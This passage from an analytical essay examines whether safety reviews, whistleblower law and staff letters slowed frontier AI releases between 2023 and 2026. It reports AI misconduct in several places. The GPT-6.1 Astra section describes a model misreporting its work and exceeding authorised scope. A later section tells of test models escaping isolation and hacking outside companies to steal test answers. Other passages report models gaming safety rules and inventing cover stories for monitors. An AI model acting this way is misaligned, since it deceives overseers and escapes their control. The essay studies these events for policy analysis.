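OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the October release because of concerns its researchers raised during internal tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds.

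Saachi Jain, now OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to exceed what OpenAI calls its "scope authorization" by continuing a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, which presumably made both faults more dangerous.

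OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes its explanation in the headline. Reuters also covered the story, but its coverage relied on the Journal's report, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) shows. The public account of why OpenAI shelved the model therefore comes mostly from Jain. That account is on the record, unlike most of what is known about Bard and GPT-4o, but Jain was speaking for the company.

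Unlike most other cases, this one has a planned launch date from before the objection. OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and it released the next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. If the new model replaced the old one, customers waited about two to six and a half weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the launch would have happened.

The delay could also be counted as zero if OpenAI had always intended to release GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Customers would then have missed an intermediate model for a few weeks but received its successor on time. The delay could have been longer than six and a half weeks if OpenAI took people off GPT-6.2 Astra to investigate what had gone wrong. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out at the time that OpenAI might still release GPT-6.1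 Astra later, so "cancelled" may be too strong.

Shelving the model also does not show that OpenAI slowed its research. Zeff reported that the company would focus on making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable.

It is also unclear how much dissent there was. The researchers raised concerns, but nobody is known to have argued for launching the model regardless. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, because businesses will not want to give long tasks to a model that misreports its work and uses tools without permission. The reviewers may have been asking for what the sales staff would have chosen anyway.

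Still, the faults were closer to loss of control than those in the earlier disputes. Bard's reviewers worried about bad answers, which a user could ignore. A model that hides what it has done and goes beyond its instructions is harder to supervise, and the same behaviour in a much more capable system could be very dangerous.

### Why this review held when others did not

The four best-documented cases differ in several ways at once.

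| Model | Evidence before the launch decision | Senior support for the reviewers | Pressure to launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Reviewers' judgement that its answers were dangerous | The head of their group removed their advice, by two people's account | ChatGPT had been out for almost four months | Released |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Unknown | Murati insisted on a review, by her account | A developer conference | Released, after a review by Murati's account |
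| GPT-4o | About a week of tests | None known | A fixed date, one day before Google's conference | Released on the date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which it did worse than its predecessor | The head of safety systems defended the decision | An October target, with GPT-6 Astra already on sale | Shelved |

Written thresholds cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI had them for GPT-4o, and its leaders still set the launch date before the tests began. Thresholds do help reviewers who have results to compare with them, because the argument is then about a measurement rather than a reviewer's unease. They may have helped in 2026, when OpenAI had just begun requiring an alignment evaluation for wider internal use of Astra. But Jain's explanation was mostly a comparison with the previous model. Such comparisons are useful even without a threshold, because it is hard to sell customers an upgrade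 that deceives them more often than the old model did.

A safety review can affect a release date only if its results arrive before the launch. The analysis that found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards came after the launch. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the results arrived while the launch was still days or weeks away. A company can therefore weaken a review by scheduling it too late, without overruling anyone.

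Senior support probably matters most. The reviewers of Bard and the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra both objected before launch, but only the Astra researchers are known to have had the support of the head of their own organisation. Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo also suggests that senior support matters. Relying on that support makes a review less independent than it looks on paper, because its strength depends on which executive oversees it. But executives may support reviewers mainly when the evidence is strong, in which case the evidence matters more than this comparison suggests.

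The two companies also faced different competitive pressure. Google had no popular chatbot when it was deciding whether to release Bard, so each month of delay left the market to ChatGPT. In September 2026 OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, so it could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and still have a new flagship to sell.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that strict safeguards at one company prevent less harm once a similar model is available elsewhere. That makes sense for misuse,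 since a criminal can switch to the rival's model, but much less sense for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger from the first.

Another case suggests that whether a release can be undone also affects the decision to delay it. In July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for more safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release it the following week but released it on 5 August, roughly three weeks late. Altman explained that the company could not take the model back once it was out. With Bard and GPT-4o, executives could tell themselves that they would fix any problems after the launch.

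A handful of cases is too few to show how much each of these factors matters, especially since failed and successful reviews become public in different ways. Failed reviews usually become public because an unhappy employee talks to a reporter, and successful ones when the company is willing to discuss them. A review that leads a team to spend two more weeks on a model before anyone has announced a release date may never become public.

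The hardest test of a safety review would be a model that customers would love, that a rival is about to match, and whose only fault is a sign that later versions might escape control. GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier case because its faults would have annoyed customers on the first day.

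## The right-to-warn letter, secrecy agreements and whistleblower law

Employees who cannot stop a release from inside the company can still warn a regulator or the public. In 2024 this was risky for staff at frontier labs because their contracts restricted what they could say, and whistleblower law gave little protection to anyone who spoke up anyway.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fitted badly

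California's general whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing an employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation happened, according to a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This works well for someone reporting that their employer secretly dumps chemicals in a river. But in 2024 no American law required an AI company to test a model for a minimum time or to show that it could still shut the model down, so a researcher who reported that a launch was dangerously rushed would usually have been reporting something legal.

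*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the same gap in federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, but it protects only government employees. Private-sector workers have to rely on laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and on state laws, most of which cover only illegal acts.

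### OpenAI's exit contracts

Two kinds of contract kept lab employees quiet. A confidentiality agreement bars people from revealing information the company has not made public, such as a test result. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even based on facts already reported in a newspaper.

OpenAI also asked departing employees for the second kind of promise, and put their vested equity at stake. Vested equity is the shares an employee has already earned, and at OpenAI it could be worth more than years of salary. William Saunders, a former member of the superalignment team, told senators that people who refused to sign would lose all of it, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Those who signed had to keep the agreement secret. They were also banned for life from criticising OpenAI and could lose their equity if they did, according to a letter to Altman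 published by Senator Warren's office (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed these terms in Vox in mid-May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Within about a week, OpenAI sent former employees a memo releasing them from the agreements. It later told senators that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former staff.

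This was an unusually quick win for OpenAI's critics. As in November 2023, it probably helped that most of the staff had money at stake, since even engineers who dismissed fears about AI had shares to lose. But OpenAI gave up only its ban on criticism, so former employees could now call the company reckless but still could not publish the confidential documents that might prove it.

In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to Senator Warren's office, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

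- banned disparagement without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- made staff keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law;
- made staff give up the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers argued that OpenAI's reforms were not enough and that the SEC should punish the company as a warning to others. They could not have reported most of the dangers they feared, because rushing a model was legal. Instead, they reported the company's contracts under the law against stopping people from talking to the SEC. Even a complete victory would have changed only the contracts. No public penalty against OpenAI is known to have followed.

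### The letter of 4 June 2024

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to make promises that the law did not require. It had 13 signatories, five of them current employees of frontier labs and eight of them former employees. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees, so Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

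The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No gagging of criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism of it over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former staff could raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, in a way that verifiably hid who they were.
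3. **Open criticism.** Staff could also raise concerns with the public, provided they protected trade secrets.
4. **No retaliation as a last resort.** A company would not punish people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

The last principle was the hardest for companies to accept because they would sometimes have to tolerate a leak. The signatories softened it by agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel once one existed. Until then, staff would remain free to go to the public, which gave companies a reason to build the channel quickly. The signatories did not settle who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed. Leaving this to each employee means one person's mistake could irreversibly expose secrets, while leaving it to the company means the promise would give staff very little protection.

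None of the four principles would have made a company slow down; someone else would have had to act on employees' warnings. The signatories did not ask for longer tests, a pause or a veto over releases. They argued that companies knew far more about the risks than they disclosed, and that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

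OpenAI made its biggest concession on employees' freedom to speak before the letter appeared, when it dropped its non-disparagement terms in May. Its anonymous hotline for safety concerns, the "Integrity Line", dated from March. By the end of July, OpenAI had also told senators that its employee handbook banned retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. These measures cover most of the letter's first principle and parts of the next two, but they do not protect an employee who takes confidential information to the public. The letter may have pushed OpenAI to put more of this in writing, but it is hard to credit it with more than that.

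No one has been able to trace a delay in any particular model to the letter. That is a harsh standard, since the letter never called for a delay, but it matters to anyone who hopes that letting insiders speak will be enough to slow AI development.

### From the letter to Congress, Sacramento and the courts

The letter made it easier for politicians to take an interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman on 8 August 2024 and asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. They also requested a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto, and asked whether OpenAI's planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute would let the institute delay or halt a model. These questions addressed deployment pace more directly than anything in the employees'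 letter, but OpenAI had no legal duty to answer them.

Warren and Trahan also noticed that OpenAI's employees seemed to have raised concerns publicly only after a product was released. Saunders's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September fits this pattern, because OpenAI had announced its o1 model a few days earlier. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called o1 the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. He said OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" in its testing, and thought it plausible that somebody could build AGI in as little as three years.

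Saunders's most specific charge was that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Only an insider could have reported this, and a company would normally want to keep it secret. Saunders asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, and compulsory testing by outsiders before and after deployment. This went further than the letter he had signed in June, because compulsory testing before deployment could delay a release. Congress did not require such testing.

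California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing catastrophic harm. It would also have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs signed a public statement urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill. Unlike the right-to-warn letter, the statement supported a law that might have delayed a model's release. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, after 165 opponents on the industry's side had argued against it.

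Former employees got more of what they wanted when they opposed OpenAI's plan to remove the nonprofit's control over its business. In April 2025, twelve of them, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, argued in a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the plan would betray the company's mission. The same month, the campaign Not for Private Gain urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the restructuring. Fortune reported that its signatories warned the plan would strip the attorneys general of their power to protect the public, who are OpenAI's beneficiaries. On 5 May, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

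The former employees got much of what they wanted, though it is uncertain how much they contributed. They could supply evidence that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit them, but the threat came from the two attorneys general, who could have gone to court over the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI was also fighting Musk. The decision settled who would govern OpenAI and did not delay the release of a model.

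### The law in late 2026

By late 2026 the law had improved for people who want to warn of dangers that are not illegal. The table compares the four main sets of rules.

| Rules | Who has protection | What they can report | Status and known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who work on critical safety risks; all employees for breaches of the law | Specific catastrophic dangers; breaches of the law | In force; no publicly confirmed use |
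| New York's RAISE Act, with existing labour law | Employees and contractors under New York law | Substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety; breaches of the law | The labour law is in force; no known use by frontier lab staff |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI company employees; contractors too in a 2026 version | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, safety or national security; breaches of the law | Still a proposal in October 2026, so nobody could have used it |
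| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | Employees, former employees and contractors, with protection for relatives against retaliation | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Extended to the AI Act in August 2026; no known use by frontier lab staff |

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, matters most because so many frontier lab employees work in California. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

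The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 protects staff only after harm has occurred, unless they are predicting a catastrophe. That exception serves most of the law's purpose, because employees can report a catastrophic danger without waiting for anyone to die. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, but the law uses that term mainly to define which employees count as safety staff and which incidents companies must report.

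The newspaper's account of how much the bill shrank was better supported. In early September 2025, amendments removed contractors and board members from its protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise by arguing that if it protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which also needed to protect their trade secrets. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that outside testing organisations also lost their protection at the last minute. Their testers are among the people best placed to notice a dangerous model, and their jobs do not depend on its launch in the way that lab employees' jobs do.

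The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies an important gain for employees, who are now protected when they report some violations that may not threaten a catastrophe. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking those rules is now illegal, so California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports it to the authorities. If executives skipped a review that their published framework required, a junior engineer could report the violation without having to prove that it might kill 50 people.

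The analysis is less encouraging about dangers that break no rule. SB 53 does not make clear which employees count as safety staff, and an employee has to judge whether a new kind of risk meets a very high threshold. A danger to 49 people would apparently fall short, whereas New York law can cover serious harm to one person. SB 53 does not protect warnings to the public, even in an emergency. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of the law, although an employee can also sue for damages.

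An employee's one real advantage in a lawsuit is that, once they show a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway.

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's existing labour law to protect whistleblowers. That law is broader than California's but of little use to someone employed in San Francisco. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further in another respect, because it can protect people who go public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. But it protects reports of breaches of EU law, so a warning about a danger has to concern a breach of one of the AI Act's duties, and the directive also offers little to an employee in California.

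Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would let workers take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had approved their own versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026), but neither was yet law.

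### Dismissals that tested the new protections

It is hard to tell whether anyone has used SB 53. The law exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, and California's attorney general does not have to publish anonymised figures until 2027, so even a successful report could have stayed secret.

Several dismissals show what the law might not cover. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use the case to show how hard retaliation is to prove. SB 53's burden of proof would make that easier, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk probably doesn't include harm to children from an unsuitable product.

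In June a former xAI engineer sued the company in a California court, saying it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok, including its safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Bias alone would not meet SB 53's threshold, so the older law on reporting violations may matter more in cases like this.

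Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said a thorough investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

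Outsiders cannot yet judge who is right. Companies need rules about sensitive information, and safety researchers can break them, but the dispute concerns a gap in SB 53. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not mention outside researchers, whose help safety staff often need to find out whether a danger is real.

The dismissals may also have discouraged other staff from speaking. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to do things that had been normal a week earlier. The three have an obvious interest in saying so. Still, whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who do not know what is allowed will probably avoid even some things that are.

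### From a protected report to a delayed model

Supporters of whistleblower protection rarely promise that it will slow AI development, but many people who worry about the pace hope that it will. For a protected report to delay a model, five things have to happen:

1. An employee notices the danger before the launch.
2. The law protects that employee, and the employee trusts it enough to make a report.
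3. The report reaches somebody who can understand it.
4. That person can order the company to wait, or persuade it to.
5. All this happens before the launch date.

Better whistleblower law mainly improves the second step, but the fourth is the weakest. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change course. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

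Suppose, as a rough illustration with invented numbers, that four of the steps each succeed 80 percent of the time, but officials can make the company wait only 10 percent of the time. A danger then leads to a delay in about 4 percent of cases. Perfect legal protection for whistleblowers would raise that to only about 5 percent, while giving officials enough power to make the company wait half the time would raise it to about 20 percent, with no change to whistleblower law.

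Timing is the next biggest weakness. Under SB 53, large developers must send monthly updates to employees who use the internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week. An employee who had used such a channel on the last day of testing might have received the first update after the model's public release.

An official response can come months after a safety incident. OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their testing environment. A protected report might have helped if managers ignored the signs, but if everyone missed them, no employee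 would have known there was anything to report.

Bonta's lawsuit also shows that an attorney general can ask a court to restrain an AI company under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The same laws might support a faster response to a well-documented warning. But judges would probably find it easier to act against a company that has already caused harm than to stop a launch because an employee predicts harm.

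The most direct way to delay a release may therefore be to report a concern inside the company. If a report reached OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee quickly, the committee could delay the release without a regulator or a judge, provided its members were willing to overrule their chief executive.

Whistleblower law could also slow a company even if no one files a report. Executives who know any employee can report a skipped review may allow more time for reviews. They might instead write less down and share test results with fewer people, which would leave fewer employees able to notice a danger. Which response is more common probably depends on how likely executives think officials are to act on a report.

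## The 2026 staff letter and the slowdowns that followed

Of the 13 people who signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024, only one was a current lab employee who gave a name. Two years later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed a staff letter warning that AI development might outpace people's ability to control it. This letter may not count as dissent, because dissenters usually want a decision that someone else refuses to make, and Amodei could postpone Anthropic's next model himself.

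Even an executive can dissent from the pace of the whole industry, because no single executive controls it. The signatories objected to that pace and argued that every company was under pressure not to slow down alone. Because they were dissenting from the race more than from any employer's decisions, their letter is an awkward test of whether dissent slows a company. When leaders share their staff's fears, a slowdown is more likely but harder to credit to the staff, because the leaders might have slowed down anyway.

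### The break-in of July 2026

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a stronger research prototype had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Both had escaped from an isolated environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. They were trying to steal the answers to the test, Nolan reported. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

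The episode arguably meets the European Union's wording for loss of control, since OpenAI could not direct models whose activities it did not know about. It does not meet the stricter wording in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had never planned to release the prototype, so withdrawing it did not delay a product.

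Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. On a podcast on 28 July, the day the staff letter came out, he suggested that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

### What the letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter of only a few sentences, says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It argues that society might therefore need the option to take more time. But it also says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone do not exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

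They did not ask any company to postpone a model, and they named no limit or date. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." They wanted to be able to slow down later if it became necessary.

Anthropic had already explained in June why this would be difficult. It argued that a lab pausing alone would mostly change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026). Several leading labs in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead.

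The signatories also disagreed about how much they wanted a slowdown, but they could all sign the request because it did not commit anyone to very much. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent.

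Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organise the letter. Guidelight's co-founder is Steven Adler, the safety researcher who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI. In Hirschman's terms, his exit later helped other employees use their voice.

### Who signed and which companies agreed

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user, includes 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. According to programmer Simon Willison's blog, the total passed 1,200 the next day and reached 1,324 by 2 August.

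About 24 percent of the signers were anonymous, compared with 46 percent for the right-to-warn letter. That is a large improvement, but it is odd that so many people hid their names on a letter their own chief executive or chief scientist had signed. Some may have worried about future employers or strangers online, and others may not have trusted their managers to keep agreeing with them.

Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed the letter by that evening, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the figures in his newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

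| Company | Estimated share of staff | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | About 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | About 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | About 10,200 |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's staff counts come from users' own profiles, so they may include people who have left and miss those who never joined the site. Trask counted signatories by searching the letter's web page for each company's name, which could count someone twice if they also left a comment. The Google row also includes signatories from all of Google, at least one of them from its cloud business, but only the staff of Google DeepMind.

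A bigger problem is that the denominators include recruiters and salespeople, who have little say over when a model is trained. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people had signed. Those signers included Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, who later defended the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic.

The letter gave its signatories much less leverage than OpenAI's staff had in November 2023, when about nine in ten employees threatened to resign unless the board met their demands. In 2026 about one in thirty signed, and nobody threatened anything. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter pointed out that the 2023 letter worked because it put pressure on the employees' own bosses, whereas the 2026 letter was addressed to a government with little wish to share decisions about AI with other countries.

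Company leaders were mostly in favour. Anthropic announced its support for the letter. OpenAI said it believed that AI progress might one day be so fast "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement" and that it hoped to help the US government develop the tools to do so. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

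Endorsing the letter required little of the companies, since it called for government action and not for changes to their own schedules. The endorsements may still have mattered later, because a company that has publicly agreed that the industry is moving dangerously fast will find it harder to dismiss the same complaint from an employee about its next model.

### Whether the letter was too mild

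Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, criticised the letter clause by clause. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it understated the danger. The signatories began by writing that AI could create a much better future, though this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts were really arguing over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would be closed immediately.

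He also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", because the public would think of models hacking companies while many signatories were thinking of AI replacing humanity. He thought better security and oversight, which the letter also mentioned, would be nearly useless against a machine that could keep improving itself. He wanted the letter to ask for the option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. Still, he was glad the letter existed and praised the signatories for being clear about automated research.

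Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He would have liked a stronger opening sentence, and he thought Soares's wording was correct. But he defended the letter because many people would not have signed it if it had said "stop". The word "pace" let people support preparations even if they didn't think a slowdown was already needed or disagreed about how likely disaster was. He thought the organisers had made the letter about as explicit as they could without losing important signatories.

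Mowshowitz is probably right about how to impress politicians, who would notice the number and seniority of the names. But Soares's complaint is stronger on the question of whether the signatories would slow their own companies. The wording that made the letter easy to sign also makes it impossible to tell how many of them would have accepted a six-month delay to the model they were working on.

### Essays and proposed limits

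Both companies had slowed some work by the end of the summer. OpenAI's pause in frontier training became public in August, and Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 1 September. Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents it had reported in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking ability. It had stopped some outside tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on them. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

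Adler told Fortune (2026) that these pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought companies had not yet used the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

Later in September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

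On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that frontier labs agree not to cross shared capability limits until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

Pachocki suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has never seen, where lower is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores on a logarithmic scale as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely options, and a score of 0.8 is equivalent to about 2.2. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8.

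Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that each lab measured the score on its own private code, so the results were not comparable. He also warned that a limit on pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, might push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be "a more dangerous path". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports his example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit based on perplexity would have treated them as equally capable.

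Pachocki acknowledged that the measure was hard to compare between labs and missed some of the gains from reasoning. His proposal is still notable because he helped run the company whose progress he wanted to limit, and Altman publicly called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. But the limits would bind OpenAI only if its rivals agreed to them too.

### Staff who thought their executives were out of touch

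Two days later, Axios described much more disagreement. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release, and that those models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

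The sources described models that got around safety rules when cheating earned a higher score, and models that hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many of the safety methods in use.

Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. A third possibility was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell outsiders only narrower products for uses such as science or business.

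Keeping models in-house would do little to prevent loss of control, since the more capable of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

Researchers and other employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is safety dissent in the ordinary sense, because the staff were complaining about the people who set their companies' schedules. Endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" had not persuaded them that their leaders understood the danger.

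Mills's sources were anonymous, and some of those who described the debates worked outside the two companies. It is unclear from the article what share of the staff "many employees" represents. Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but few compared with the roughly 16,000 people Trask found at the two companies on LinkedIn. The article is good evidence that the disagreement existed, but weak evidence of how common each view was.

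An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson cited delays to a recent model's pretraining to allow more time for security.

### What Anthropic held back

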